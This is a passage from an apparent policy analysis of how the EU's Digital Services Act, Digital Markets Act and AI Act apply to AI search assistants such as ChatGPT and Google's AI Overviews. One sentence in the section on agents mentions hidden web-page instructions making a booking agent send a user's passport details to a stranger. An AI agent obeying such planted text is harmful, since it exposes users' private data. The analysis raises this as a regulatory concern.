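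Competition law and the Digital Markets Act may change AI Overviews sooner than the DSA or the AI Act. The Commission has asked publishers about Google's AI opt-out, which is meant to leave their ordinary search rankings unaffected, and about Google's plan to combine AI Overviews and AI Mode. Their answers about the opt-out could decide an EU antitrust investigation that might end in a fine, according to Reuters' *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Google announced the opt-out in June, so publishers might get some control over their work before the Commission opens a DSA case. Under the Digital Markets Act, the Commission took about three months from opening proceedings on Google's search data to publishing draft measures, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026). Sharing that data with rivals could increase competition with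 AI Overviews but wouldn't correct false answers in them. *Rolling with the Punches* also warns that including AI chatbots among those rivals might help replace Google with a technology whose economics regulators understand less well.

### Risks that a search label and a yearly cycle miss

The number of users is a good guide to how much harm a search assistant could do by giving the wrong polling date. It is a poor guide to the risk from dangerous capabilities, because one person with a model that can find and exploit software flaws could do serious damage whether the service has 100,000 users or 100 million.

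Article 34 of the DSA covers public security, so OpenAI can't ignore such dangers in ChatGPT. But the article concerns risks from a service in the EU, and a DSA auditor is likely to know more about compliance than about biological weapons. The AI Act is better suited to this because its code of practice for general-purpose models specifically lists weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation as risks to assess. Its weak point is the compute threshold, since a smaller model could become dangerous without crossing it. The Commission can designate such a model, but only after it notices the danger.

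Assistants that act for their users fit both laws poorly. Lorente and Gardhouse describe OpenAI's ambition to turn ChatGPT into a kind of operating system, in which AI agents use other tools and handle payments and data transfers. People might then stop visiting websites themselves. The DSA defines a search engine as a service that "returns results", which describes finding a hotel much better than booking and paying for it.

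A booking agent could book the wrong dates, or hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent send the user's passport details to a stranger. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act covers privacy and consumer protection, so these failures could belong in OpenAI's risk assessment if the agent is part of the designated service or a "related system". If it is neither, the AI Act still requires OpenAI to manage the model's systemic risks, but a single wrong booking is not a systemic risk, so the customer would have to rely on contract and consumer law.

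Companies can also replace a model between yearly assessments. If OpenAI changed ChatGPT's model every three months after its first assessment, that assessment would cover only the first of the four models people used that year. OpenAI initially decides for itself whether a new model requires another assessment before launch.

The AI Act partly fills this gap because its duties apply throughout a model's life and include reporting serious incidents without undue delay. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA contain no similar duty. But a search assistant can change while its model stays the same. Google could halve the number of sources behind each overview, or show overviews for medical questions that previously had none, without altering Gemini. An evaluation of the model would miss both changes, while a DSA assessment should catch them, though possibly months later.

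### The DSA as a template for overseeing AI

Lorente and Gardhouse make the broadest case for using the DSA. They argue that, in all four of the DSA's risk groups, ChatGPT raises concerns similarly serious to those raised by existing search engines and platforms. They say regulators should focus on what a service does, regardless of its technology. They also argue that applying the DSA to ChatGPT would set a precedent for other services that mix search, conversation and user content. Their argument is strongest for harms that depend on many people seeing the same kind of answer, and weaker for dangerous capabilities, which the DSA's risk groups were not written to describe.

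The European Commission agrees that AI systems can qualify as search engines or platforms and should then have the same duties as other very large services. It considers the threshold of 45 million users well calibrated and points to how quickly it designated new shopping platforms, such as Shein, which it designated two months after the company reported 108 million users. ChatGPT's designation is less encouraging. It took more than ten months, apparently because the Commission had to decide what kind of service an AI chatbot is as well as count its users.

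A court ruling may make this easier. In September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the designation of Zalando, a shop that sells its own goods alongside those of other traders. Zalando couldn't show which of its 83 million users had seen the other traders' offers, so the court allowed the Commission to count them all. An AI company that can't separate its search users from its other users might also have all of them counted. The ruling concerns a platform, though, and the DSA counts search engine users differently.

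Parliament and the Council have made the DSA assessment the starting point for assessing AI in designated services. They justify the Commission's role by citing these services' reach and their potential to cause "complex and large societal harms". Another, more practical argument is that the DSA covers the finished product, including its sources, interface and effects on other websites, and many of the faults in AI search arise there. The DSA also gives outside researchers a legal route to data, which the AI Act's rules for models do not.

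The first objections are to classifying chatbots as search engines. The Wolters Kluwer analysis questions whether chatbots with search functions automatically fit the definition in the Digital Markets Act, which is almost the same as the DSA's, because people often use them for other purposes. Christel Schaldemose made a similar objection to the label for ChatGPT. A regulator could accept the label for ChatGPT and still find it useless for a model that writes software or runs a company's accounts without searching the web for users.

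The Commission's staff raise a different objection when they explain why recital 118 is hard to apply. DSA duties start once a service is large, but some AI risks exist before release. Lowering the user threshold wouldn't solve this, because even a threshold of one user would come too late for a model stolen during development.

For some harms, legislators chose a ban instead of relying on risk assessments. After the spread of AI tools that undress people in photographs, they used the 2026 amendments to ban AI systems that generate such images without consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider of a general image tool can avoid the ban by having reasonable and adequate safeguards. Regulators will still have to judge those safeguards, but they won't first have to show that the harm is "systemic". For harms that almost everyone agrees are unacceptable, a ban is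 probably easier to enforce than a duty to assess and mitigate risks. A ban on wrong answers would work badly, since no search assistant can avoid them entirely.

In its report, the Commission found the DSA's definitions suitable for now but warned that progress in generative AI might require revisiting them when it evaluates the whole law, which it must do by 17 November 2027. ChatGPT's first audit report is not due until about six weeks after that deadline.
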